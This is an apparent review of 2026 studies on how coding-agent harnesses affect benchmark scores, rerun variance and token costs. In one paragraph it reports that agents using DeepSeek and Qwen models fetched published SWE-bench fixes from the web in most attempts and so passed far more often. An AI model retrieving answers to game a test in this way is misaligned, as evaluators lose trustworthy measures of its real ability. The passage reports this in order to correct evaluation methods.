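Averaged over the four models, Claude Code scored 0.2 points higher than mini-SWE-agent, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. This is the best evidence so far that a minimal loop is a fair baseline for repairing software, since a far more elaborate product scored only slightly higher. The Qwen models did slightly better in the minimal loop and the other two did slightly better in Claude Code, so these differences partly cancel in the average. For any single model, the data rule out only a gap of more than 5 points.

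OpenCode's loss of 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B is the clearest exception. Its configuration limited each response to 32,000 tokens, and it didn't ask the model to continue when a response was cut off. This ended 34 attempts, and all but one of them failed, usually with no change to the code. Claude Code had responses cut off in 52 attempts but prompted the model to continue, and only one attempt ended at the limit. When Liu and Han left out tasks on which either harness hit a limit or lost an attempt to a fault, the gaps fell to 3.4 and 4.6 points. Cut-off responses therefore probably explain about half of the loss. With a higher limit on the affected tasks, OpenCode's successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which is consistent with this explanation but could be chance.

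With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode instead led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks and was ahead in both runs. This is the largest of 21 differences on a small set, so it probably overstates the true effect. On the larger set, the same two harnesses were less than 2 points apart with this model.

Liu and Han also tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 400 spreadsheet tasks and 150 data-analysis tasks. On the spreadsheet tasks, they ruled out a gap of more than 2 points between any two harnesses. On the data-analysis tasks, Claude Code ranked first in one run and last in the next.

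The harness had a larger and more consistent effect on cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much per attempt as the cheapest, and the harnesses ranked in the same order by cost in the rerun. Claude Code cost 4.28 yuan per solved task and OpenCode 1.36, with no detectable difference in successes. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, the gap in cost per attempt was only 8%.

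A minimal loop doesn't always use the fewest tokens. Claude Code's system prompt and tool definitions take up 16,600 tokens in every call, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took an average of 141 steps and Claude Code 104. Each step resends the whole history, so at the growth per step that Liu and Han measured, input would total about 10.4 million tokens for mini-SWE-agent and 8.8 million for Claude Code.

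### Ten runs of the same agent

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the variation between reruns in more depth, on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran each combination of three open models, two simple harnesses and two temperature settings ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

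Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. Model servers still produce small numerical differences, depending on the hardware and how they group requests, and one different token early in a run can change what the agent does next. Temperature zero also lowered some scores, so evaluators who use it for repeatability may get a worse score that is no more repeatable. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding agents, fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in one harness.

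If single-run scores have a standard deviation of σ, the number of runs per agent needed to detect a gain of Δ four times in five is

k = 2 × (2.8σ / Δ)²

With a run-to-run standard deviation (σ) of 1.5 points, a typical value in these data, detecting a 2-point gain takes nine runs of each agent and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports that Bjarnason and colleagues' own power analysis gives the same numbers. Many papers claim gains of 2 or 3 points from one run per agent.

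The same data contain a harness effect far too large to be due to chance. Devstral-2, a coding model from Mistral, averaged 63.5% in one harness and 34.9% in the other, while the standard deviation between its runs was at most 1.7 points. Both harnesses only append to the context, so a difference in compaction can't explain the gap. Rerun noise is therefore a reason to doubt small gaps between harnesses, but it doesn't show that harnesses don't matter in general.

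A single task can be even noisier than a benchmark average. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored the result on flights the agents had not seen. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. The standard deviation between runs of a typical pairing was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. Comparing three runs of each would have put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time, and separating the agents reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Keeping the best of three attempts still gave a better program, so a few runs can produce good work even when they are too few to rank the agents.

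### Gaps that come from the connection to the benchmark

Other researchers have reported much larger differences between harnesses, some of which have little to do with how well the harness works as an agent. In *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026), the general-purpose harness OpenClaw solved 19.3% of 350 software tasks with a minimal adapter and 71.2% with a full one. Both figures are averages of three runs with GLM 5.1.

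The minimal adapter had the model write its changes as a patch, a text file that lists the lines to add and remove. The grader couldn't apply 69% of these patches, often because of a wrong line number or a missing line break. The full adapter let the model edit the files directly and generated the patch from the result, and fewer than 1.5% of patches failed. An earlier version of the paper gave scores of 19.1% and 73.4%. Anyone who compared OpenClaw in its minimal adapter with a well-connected ReAct loop would have found a gap of some 50 points but learned almost nothing about either design.

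With full adapters for all seven harnesses, Zheng and colleagues still found gaps of 10 points with two models and 24 with a third, Qwen 3.6-flash. Three runs on 350 tasks give a standard error of about 1.1 points at a 13% flip rate, so chance does not explain these gaps. Much of the spread comes from one very lean harness, GenericAgent, which came last with every model but was the cheapest. Without it and a variant that Zheng and colleagues evolved from it, the gaps fall to 4, 6 and 10 points.

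Access to published answers can also create a gap. The tasks in SWE-bench come from public repositories, so the real fix is usually online. In early runs with web access, Liu and Han found that agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the fix in 312 of 439 attempts. These agents passed 96% of the time when they fetched it, compared with 71% when they never used the network. The Claude models fetched it in 4 of 445 attempts. Liu and Han discarded all these runs and blocked the network. Otherwise, a harness with a good web tool could have scored higher just by finding more of the published fixes. Zheng and colleagues found the same problem inside the test environment, where some repositories still held later versions of the code. Removing those versions lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score by 8 points.

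### Single runs and particular pairings

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks, once each. The gap between the best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and 39.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B. Liu and Han cite a spread of 23.8 points from an earlier version, which used six harnesses.

As with the three loops on GAIA, chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst harnesses. If each harness's average varied between reruns with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the gap among seven equally good harnesses would be about 4 points. The smaller gaps in *Harness-Bench* are therefore weak evidence of a harness effect. But one harness, Nanobot, came last with six of the ten models, which would rarely happen by chance. The five best harnesses had overall averages within a point of each other,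 which fits Liu and Han's finding that mature harnesses perform similarly. The results also show that a weaker harness can lower scores by several points.

Yao, Tan and colleagues also checked whether matching the harness to the model improves results. They chose the best harness for each model on some of the tasks and tested the choice on the rest, where a lead due to chance would not carry over. Compared with using one harness for all models, this raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points but left average scores almost unchanged. This suggests that the model-harness interaction is real but usually small, with a few severe exceptions.

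Such an exception may generalise poorly. Qwen3.8-27B performed best with OpenCode in *Harness-Bench* but worst with it in Liu and Han's larger set. The two studies used different tasks and settings, so a reader could not have predicted either result from the other.

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the most striking reversal. The team ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra in four configurable harnesses on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, with one counted run per task.

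| Harness | Tasks solved by Claude Opus 5 | Tasks solved by GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 | +7.9 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 | −12.7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 | −17.5 |
| PI | 19 | 38 | −30.2 |

Li and colleagues did not measure variation between runs, so the standard error of one model's lead over the other can only be estimated roughly. It is 6.4 points if the two models disagree on 26% of tasks, the median for a model swap in Liu and Han's data. Claude's lead in OpenHands is then only 1.2 standard errors and could easily be chance. GPT's lead in PI is far too large to be explained by chance, even if the models disagree on 40% of tasks and the standard error is 8 points. The data therefore don't establish that Claude is better in OpenHands, but they do show that the gap between the models depends heavily on the harness.

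The transcripts suggest two reasons. PI's command line has no default time limit, so a command that never returns leaves the agent waiting until the run ends. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limit on more than half of its commands. PI also ends a run when the output limit cuts off a response, much as OpenCode did with Qwen3.8-27B. Neither fault concerns planning or the control loop, and a developer could fix both in a few lines of code.

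A tight limit on context can have a similar effect. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave an agent a window of 20,480 tokens. Shortening old tool results and responding when the agent got stuck raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. A plain ReAct loop is a poor baseline under such a limit because it fills the window with old output. Liu and Han's study used much larger windows, and the minimal loop often overflowed with only one model, Qwen3.8-27B, mostly on tasks that the other harnesses also failed.

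### Paired results on other coding tasks

Dan, Da and colleagues repeated the comparison in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), using a corrected set of 642 software tasks with the network blocked. They ran three open-weight models in mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi, the harness that Li and colleagues call PI. Each cell gives the number of tasks that only the first harness solved, then the number that only the second solved.

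| Model | mini-SWE-agent and Pi | mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode | Pi and OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 15, 21 | 15, 20 | 12, 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 20, 10 | 8, 9 | 6, 17 |
| Inkling | 64, 27 | 23, 34 | 18, 66 |

For GLM-5.3, the splits are close to even, and McNemar's test gives p-values of 0.41 or more. Kimi K3's 6–17 split has a p-value of 0.03, which is unremarkable among nine comparisons. The minimal loop again did about as well as the other harnesses. The clear exception was Inkling in Pi, which scored 5.8 points lower than Inkling in mini-SWE-agent and 7.5 points lower than Inkling in OpenCode.

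GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved about 96% to 98% of the tasks in every harness, so a better harness could improve their scores only slightly. The small differences between harnesses for these two models may not hold on harder tasks. Inkling solved 84% to 92%, so its scores had more room to vary.

Stronger models may depend less on the harness. Yao, Tan and colleagues found that models with higher average scores varied less across harnesses (rank correlation −0.76). The blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) analysed published scores for 13 models in their own harnesses and in a generic one with only a command line. The more capable models tended to lose less in the generic harness (p = 0.051). The pattern is plausible, since a strong model can work around an awkward tool, but it has clear exceptions. Claude Opus 5, a leading model, solved 17 fewer tasks in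 PI than in OpenHands.

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared developers' own harnesses with a neutral one, deepagents, on 80 private tasks, with two runs per combination. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower in Anthropic's harness than in the neutral one (95% interval −10.0 to +7.5), and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher in OpenAI's (−4.4 to +6.9). These intervals are wide enough that, for both models, either harness could still have a useful advantage.

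For Claude, the near-zero average combines two opposite results. Claude scored 9.0 points lower with its own harness on 61 repository tasks and 23.7 points higher on 19 programming-contest problems. A test for a difference in effect between the two groups gave a p-value of 0.003. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data and treats the result as a pattern to test again. If the pattern holds up, a benchmark's mix of tasks could determine which harness appears better. Arjmandi also selected the 80 tasks to include every one on which the two developers' agents had disagreed in an earlier run, so the averages don't describe ordinary tasks.

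### Whether rankings survive

An evaluator who only wants to know which model is better may not need accurate scores, as long as the ranking is right. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) seems reassuring on this point. Across eight benchmarks and 33 harnesses, rankings stayed stable when predictions were applied to a new harness, with rank correlations of 0.90 or more, while predictions of the actual scores became much worse.

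To get these figures, Ndzomga chose a subset of tasks using results from some harnesses, then checked whether the subset ranked agents in another harness in the same order as the full benchmark did. The result shows that evaluators can save money by running fewer tasks, especially ones that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. It doesn't show that models keep their order when the harness changes. The subset's results also count toward the full score, so a lucky run on those tasks raises both scores and makes them agree more closely.

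*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures agreement between harnesses on a scale where 1 means they rank models the same way. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, a set of tasks about reproducing research results, but only 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, a set of web tasks. The second estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from almost 0 to 0.58. Still, the difference suggests that a ranking from one ReAct loop may be much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

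Reruns also show how much a ranking varies by chance. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), eight agents attempted a set of program-optimisation tasks three times. Between any two rounds, two or three of the 28 pairs of agents switched order, and the agents in those pairs were always close in the ranking. If changing the harness reorders only that many pairs, it has altered the ranking no more than a rerun would.

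## Removing parts and reading transcripts: what the harness contributes and what it costs

To find out which parts of a harness matter, researchers remove or replace one part at a time (ablation) or read transcripts to see where runs go wrong. Both methods also help explain why two harnesses can solve about the same number of tasks at very different costs.

### Switching off one part at a time

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, kept a single ReAct loop fixed and varied three parts around it: planning, tools and context management. They tested three sizes of Nemotron-3, an open model family from NVIDIA, and Mistral-Medium-3.5 on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. For each model and benchmark, they combined four window sizes with five ways of managing the context:

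- **None:** the run ends with an error when the context outgrows the window.
- **Elision:** the harness replaces the text of old tool results with short stubs.
- **Elision with recall:** the harness also stores the originals, and the model can fetch them back.
- **Summarisation:** the model summarises the older part of the history.
- **Staged:** elision with recall starts at 60% of the usable window, and summarisation starts at 85%.

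Two more settings, one without planning and one with only bash (a command line), bring the total to 22 for each of eight model-benchmark pairs, or 176 overall. Each setting ran once per task.

Context management mattered most when the window was small. The table gives success rates on SWE-bench Verified, with window sizes in thousands of tokens.

| Model | 32k, none (%) | 32k, staged (%) | 128k, none (%) | 128k, staged (%) |
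|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 9.4 | 21.2 | 24.8 | 25.2 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 11.4 | 42.2 | 40.2 | 44.0 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 6.4 | 55.6 | 59.8 | 65.8 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 12.6 | 63.8 | 67.4 | 68.6 |

Averaged over the models and the four methods, managing the context added 35.7 points at 32k, 15.9 at 64k, 5.5 at 96k and 2.7 at 128k. Over the same range, the share of unmanaged runs that overflowed fell from 78.7% to 8.7%, while no managed run overflowed. On Terminal-Bench, the gain shrank from 9.5 to 2.8 points.

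The transcripts support the explanation that management helps mainly by preventing overflow. At 32k, the median unmanaged run on SWE-bench lasted only 20 to 30 turns, and most runs ended while the agent was still looking for the code to change. Managed runs went through the same phases in much the same proportions, but they lasted long enough to reach editing and testing. At 128k, managed and unmanaged runs behaved much the same.

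The choice of method had little effect on accuracy. Recall added almost nothing because models rarely retrieved the old results. In 36 of the 64 settings that offered recall, no model used it. Elision with recall beat plain elision in 15 of 32 comparisons, lost in 14 and tied in three.

At 32k, the bare loop was a seriously misleading baseline because it hid nearly all of the difference in ability between Nemotron-3 550B and the 30B version. With staged management, the larger model scored 34 points higher. Without it, the larger model scored three points lower, a difference that could be chance. Inspect's react() also ends a run on overflow by default, so it carries the same risk on tasks that fill the window. At 128k, the bare loop was a reasonable baseline for three of the four models, but it lowered the 550B model's score by 5 to 8 points. Evaluators should therefore include simple context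 management in baselines for long tasks, or at least report the share of runs that overflowed.

### Planning and tools

Fan and colleagues tested planning and tools only with staged management and a 128k window. When planning was on, the model had to write a plan and keep it up to date, and the harness added the current plan to every call. The full tool set had separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, as well as bash. These are the results on SWE-bench Verified, with the average cost of an attempt in brackets:

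| Model | Planning and all tools | No planning | Bash only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% ($0.09) | 13.6% ($0.02) | 10.2% ($0.03) |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% ($0.34) | 46.6% ($0.25) | 42.4% ($0.35) |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% ($2.33) | 67.8% ($3.31) | 69.4% ($1.11) |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% ($3.14) | 69.0% ($4.65) | 45.4% ($1.72) |

Planning nearly doubled the success rate of the weakest model (30B). For the two strongest, it reduced costs by about 30% and made no clear difference to accuracy. Judging by the transcripts, planning seems to have helped for different reasons. Without it, the 30B model's median run lasted 5 turns instead of 40, and 69% of its runs ended before it had edited anything. The stronger models kept testing a fix long after making it, and planning made them stop sooner.

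The 30B model may have needed prompting to continue more than it needed a plan. If its short runs ended because it replied without calling a tool, a message telling it to go on, like the one in react(), might have rescued many of them. Fan and colleagues didn't test this. They also note that their results concern one planning mechanism, not planning in general.

With bash alone, Nemotron-3 550B scored 3.6 points higher on SWE-bench than with all the tools, at about half the cost. It could combine several operations in one command. The 120B model did about as well either way on SWE-bench. The 30B model did much worse with bash alone, partly because it kept calling tools that no longer existed. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its bash-only runs ended after such a call. A harness that returned an error message and let the model try again might have reduced that loss.

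Fan and colleagues conclude that models proficient in bash can do without other tools, but the results for Mistral-Medium-3.5 were mixed. With bash alone, it scored 6.7 points higher on Terminal-Bench and 23.2 points lower on SWE-bench, though the Terminal-Bench gain is too small to be conclusive on 89 tasks. A third of its bash-only runs on SWE-bench ended without editing any file, compared with 1.2% of runs with the full tool set. Proficiency in bash therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the model. The bash-only version also lost the automatic checks that the harness ran after each edit, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools.

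Baselines such as mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a command line, can disadvantage a model that has learned to work through a different interface. Mistral scored slightly higher than Nemotron-3 550B with the full tool set, but 24 points lower with bash alone.

### Why loops are expensive

A loop resends its whole context at every step. If the preamble (the instructions, tool definitions and task) has P tokens and each step adds g more, the total input over n steps is

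nP + g n(n − 1)/2

The preamble's share grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the history's share grows roughly with the square. For a run with n = 40 and g = 1,000:

| Preamble | Preamble tokens sent | History tokens sent | Total input |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = 1,000 | 40,000 | 780,000 | 820,000 |
| P = 15,000 | 600,000 | 780,000 | 1,380,000 |

These preamble lengths are realistic. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that the system prompt and tool definitions take up about 12,800 tokens in Claude Code, 11,400 in Codex and 240 in a loop with only a bash tool.

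The larger preamble adds 68% to the total, but a harness can offset that by finishing in fewer steps. With P = 15,000, a 28-step run sends 798,000 tokens, slightly fewer than the 40-step run with the small preamble. A harness with both a large preamble and more steps is very expensive. On matched tasks in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code's preamble was 12 to 15 times as large as that of Pi, a much leaner harness, and Claude Code took 2 to 7 times as many turns. Each success cost 5 to 30 times as much, at similar success rates. About half of Claude Code's tool calls ran tests, compared with 22% of Pi's.

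The same quantities determine when a bare loop overflows. With P = 1,000 and g = 1,000, a 32,000-token window is full at step 32, close to where Fan and colleagues' unmanaged runs ended. With P = 15,000, it is full at step 18.

Caching lowers the bill without changing what the model reads. A provider can keep its processed version of the opening part of a prompt, and it then charges less when the next call begins with the same text. Each token costs the full price once, when it enters the context, and a fraction r of the price each time the harness sends it again. In full-price tokens, the input then costs

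[P + g(n − 1)] + r [total − P − g(n − 1)]

If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price (r = 0.1), the 40-step run costs as much as 118,000 full-price tokens with the small preamble and 186,600 with the large one. Caching cuts both bills by about 86%. The large preamble still costs 58% more, but the difference shrinks from 560,000 full-price tokens to 68,600.

Actual savings tend to be smaller because caches expire and the model's output isn't discounted. Another post on investor Tomasz Tunguz's blog, *aftermarket harnesses*, cites a study of 500 long agent sessions in which caching reduced costs by 41% to 80%.

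When a harness shortens an old tool result, it can also cancel its own savings, because all the tokens after the edit lose their cache discount and cost the full price again. Fan and colleagues found staged management the cheapest method on average, but they list a single input price for each model, with no discount for cached tokens. With caching, the ranking might change, especially for methods that edit the history often. The Belgian research institute imec warns in its test, *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, that caching errors and agents stuck in loops can greatly inflate a bill.

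### Similar scores at different prices

*HarnessTax*, a 2026 study by Pan, Yang and colleagues at UC Berkeley and the evaluation company Arena, ran seven models in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Pi. A Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *HarnessTax* (2026), describes the design. The team randomly chose 30 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of relatively self-contained bug fixes, and 30 from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Every combination of model and harness attempted each task three times, with a limit of 100 turns. The team calculated all costs from one price list dated 1 September 2026 to keep discounts and subscriptions out of the comparison.

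Success rates hardly changed with the harness, but costs differed by up to five times. *The Harness Margin Opportunity* (Tunguz, 2026) reports no significant difference in quality in any of 42 comparisons between harnesses. On SWE-bench Lite, the most expensive harness cost between 1.1 and 5.1 times as much as the cheapest, depending on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol cost 71% less in Pi than in Claude Code. *Same model, 5x the bill, depending on the harness* (Fuentes Leone, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 solved about 97% of tasks in all three harnesses but cost twice as much in Claude Code as in Pi.

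The cost differences are more convincing than the absence of quality differences. If reruns flipped 13% of outcomes, as in Liu and Han's data, three runs on 30 tasks would give a standard error of 3.8 points, and a real gap would need to be about 11 points to be detected 80% of the time. When a model already solves 97% of the tasks, a better harness can also raise the success rate by at most 3 points.

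Other measurements give a similar range. Liu and Han found cost differences from under 10% to three or four times, depending on the model. Runta, a company that sells agent infrastructure, compared 22 harnesses and five models over 27,280 runs in *Introducing FrontierHarness Eval v1.1*. Depending on the model, the average task cost 1.8 to 5.0 times as much in the most expensive harness as in the cheapest, and each model had a different best-value harness.

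In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) report a far larger gap. They ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger benchmark related to Terminal-Bench.

| Harness | Success, Qwen 3.6 Plus (%) | Tokens per solved task | Success, MiniMax M2.5 (%) | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48 | 28,142 | 38 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50 | 841,201 | 46 | 843,286 |
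| OpenCode | 50 | 1,147,740 | 46 | 1,546,977 |

For a given model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 points across harnesses, and OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Vats and Golev link the gap in token use partly to turns in which the agent neither changed a file nor ran a new command. But OpenCode averaged only about two of these out of more than twenty turns per task, so such turns can't explain much of the gap.

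The 40-fold gap is probably too high. With Qwen, Goose averaged 18 turns and 13,500 tokens per attempt, or about 750 tokens per turn. That is too few for a loop that resends its instructions, tool definitions and history every turn. Vats and Golev took Goose's figure from a single total that the harness reports, whereas the totals for the other two harnesses include cached tokens. If Goose's figure is the size of the context at the last call, the formula above gives a true gap of two to five times, in line with the other studies. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting as a possible contributor but consider the ratio robust.

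Arjmandi's comparison of developers' own harnesses with a neutral one shows how much cost figures can depend on usage records. An error in reading those records invalidated the costs in the first version. In the corrected version, published in September 2026, each success with Claude Opus 4.8 was 30% to 60% more expensive in the neutral harness than in Anthropic's own. But 58 runs left no usage record, and the ratio of the two costs could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3 depending on which harness they belong to.

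### Reporting accuracy with cost

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues argued for reporting accuracy and cost together in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), before their work on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Calling a model repeatedly can raise accuracy, so a developer can climb a leaderboard just by spending more. On short programming problems, they found that simple retry strategies matched elaborate published agents at a much lower cost. They recommended plotting accuracy against cost and looking for the agents that no other agent beats on both.

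Cost per attempt can mislead when many runs fail early. In the 32k experiment on SWE-bench, an unmanaged run of Nemotron-3 550B cost $0.26 and a staged run cost $1.45, but the unmanaged runs were cheaper only because most of them stopped before they had done much. Dividing by the success rates gives $4.06 per solved task for unmanaged runs and $2.61 for staged runs.

A few runaway attempts can also dominate an average. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Agents Fail* that, for one pairing of model and harness, 5% of the attempts at software tasks used about 83% of the tokens. A useful cost report therefore gives the median as well as the mean. It also includes failed attempts, counts new input, cached input and output tokens separately, and gives dated prices so that readers can recalculate the costs when prices change.

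### Whether a transcript can show what to blame

Earlier researchers also sorted failures into types, by hand in the 2022 ReAct experiments and with successive checks in VAKRA. But each study used a single loop, so the labels can't show whether another harness would have prevented the failure. *When Agents Fail* compares the same models across harnesses to examine whether the model or the harness is to blame. Its main analysis covers three models, four harnesses and six benchmarks with 739 tasks in total. Each model gets four attempts at each task with each harness, for 35,472 scheduled attempts.

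Zhang, Zhang and colleagues don't blame the model or the harness for each failure. They sort attempts by how they ended:

- **Clean completion:** the run ended normally and left something the grader could score, right or wrong.
- **Abnormal ending:** the run crashed, timed out or stopped for some other irregular reason.
- **Failed handoff:** the run ended normally but left nothing the grader could score.

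They then compare each pairing's rate of clean completion with the rate predicted from the averages for its model and its harness. The difference is the model-harness interaction, calculated in the same way as γ in *MedicalHarness* but for clean completion instead of scores. Kimi K2.7 in Codex CLI was 17.6 points below the prediction on 45 hard software tasks and 14.4 points above it on LOCA-Bench, which tests work with very long contexts. The interaction averaged 0.1 over all six benchmarks, so the average alone would not have revealed either effect.

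Scores also varied with the pairing of model and harness. On the software tasks, MiniMax M3 averaged 62.8% in OpenCode and 30.6% in Codex CLI. On LOCA-Bench, it averaged 87.0% in Codex CLI and no more than 24.0% in the other three harnesses. These gaps are too large to be chance, and they are much wider than most of those Liu and Han found. The two studies' results agree where they overlap. Qwen3.6-35B in OpenCode solved an average of 10 of the 45 software tasks here and 11 in both of Liu and Han's runs, on what appear to be the same tasks. The larger gaps come mainly from models and harnesses that Liu and Han didn't test.

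How a run ended is an objective record, but it is a poor guide to whether the agent did the work. Among Arjmandi's runs, 22 of the 81 that hit the time limit had already produced a correct fix. The reverse also happens, as Kimi K2.7 shows on ClawMark, a set of office tasks that span several simulated days:

| Harness | Clean completions (%) | Average score | Attempts with a missing action (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
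| Codex CLI | 100.0 | 12.0 | 6.8 |
| Pi | 99.3 | 11.9 | 40.5 |
| OpenCode | 88.0 | 70.4 | 0 |
| DeepAgents | 53.3 | 58.7 | 0 |

The last column comes from a scripted audit of the transcripts, which looked for replies in which the model announced an action in its reasoning but produced neither a tool call nor any visible text. These gaps occurred only in the two harnesses with very low scores, but they can't explain a deficit of about 50 points, because within each of those harnesses, attempts with a gap scored less than 1.3 points below attempts without one. The other two models scored 53 to 63 in the same two harnesses, which suggests that the cause is specific to Kimi's connection with them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues didn't identify the cause.

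Failure labels can also reflect the rules of the harness. Vats and Golev sorted failures into six types and concluded that each harness has its own failure pattern, largely independent of the model. OpenCode never ran out of turns in their data because it had no turn limit. They describe Goose's failures as mostly faulty reasoning, with 20 such failures for Qwen and 15 for MiniMax. But OpenCode had 15 and 16, and only OpenHands-SDK clearly differed, with 3 and 1. The breakdown also lists 133 solved attempts, while the published success rates work out to 139.

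An ablation can test an explanation that a transcript only suggests. Fan and colleagues could connect the 30B model's early endings to planning because they had run the same tasks with and without planning. The equivalent test for Kimi on ClawMark would be to rerun the 100 tasks with Pi set to prompt the model again after every empty reply. If the score stayed near 12, that would rule out the missing actions as the main cause, and the next thing to check would be how the harness passes tool results and images to the model.
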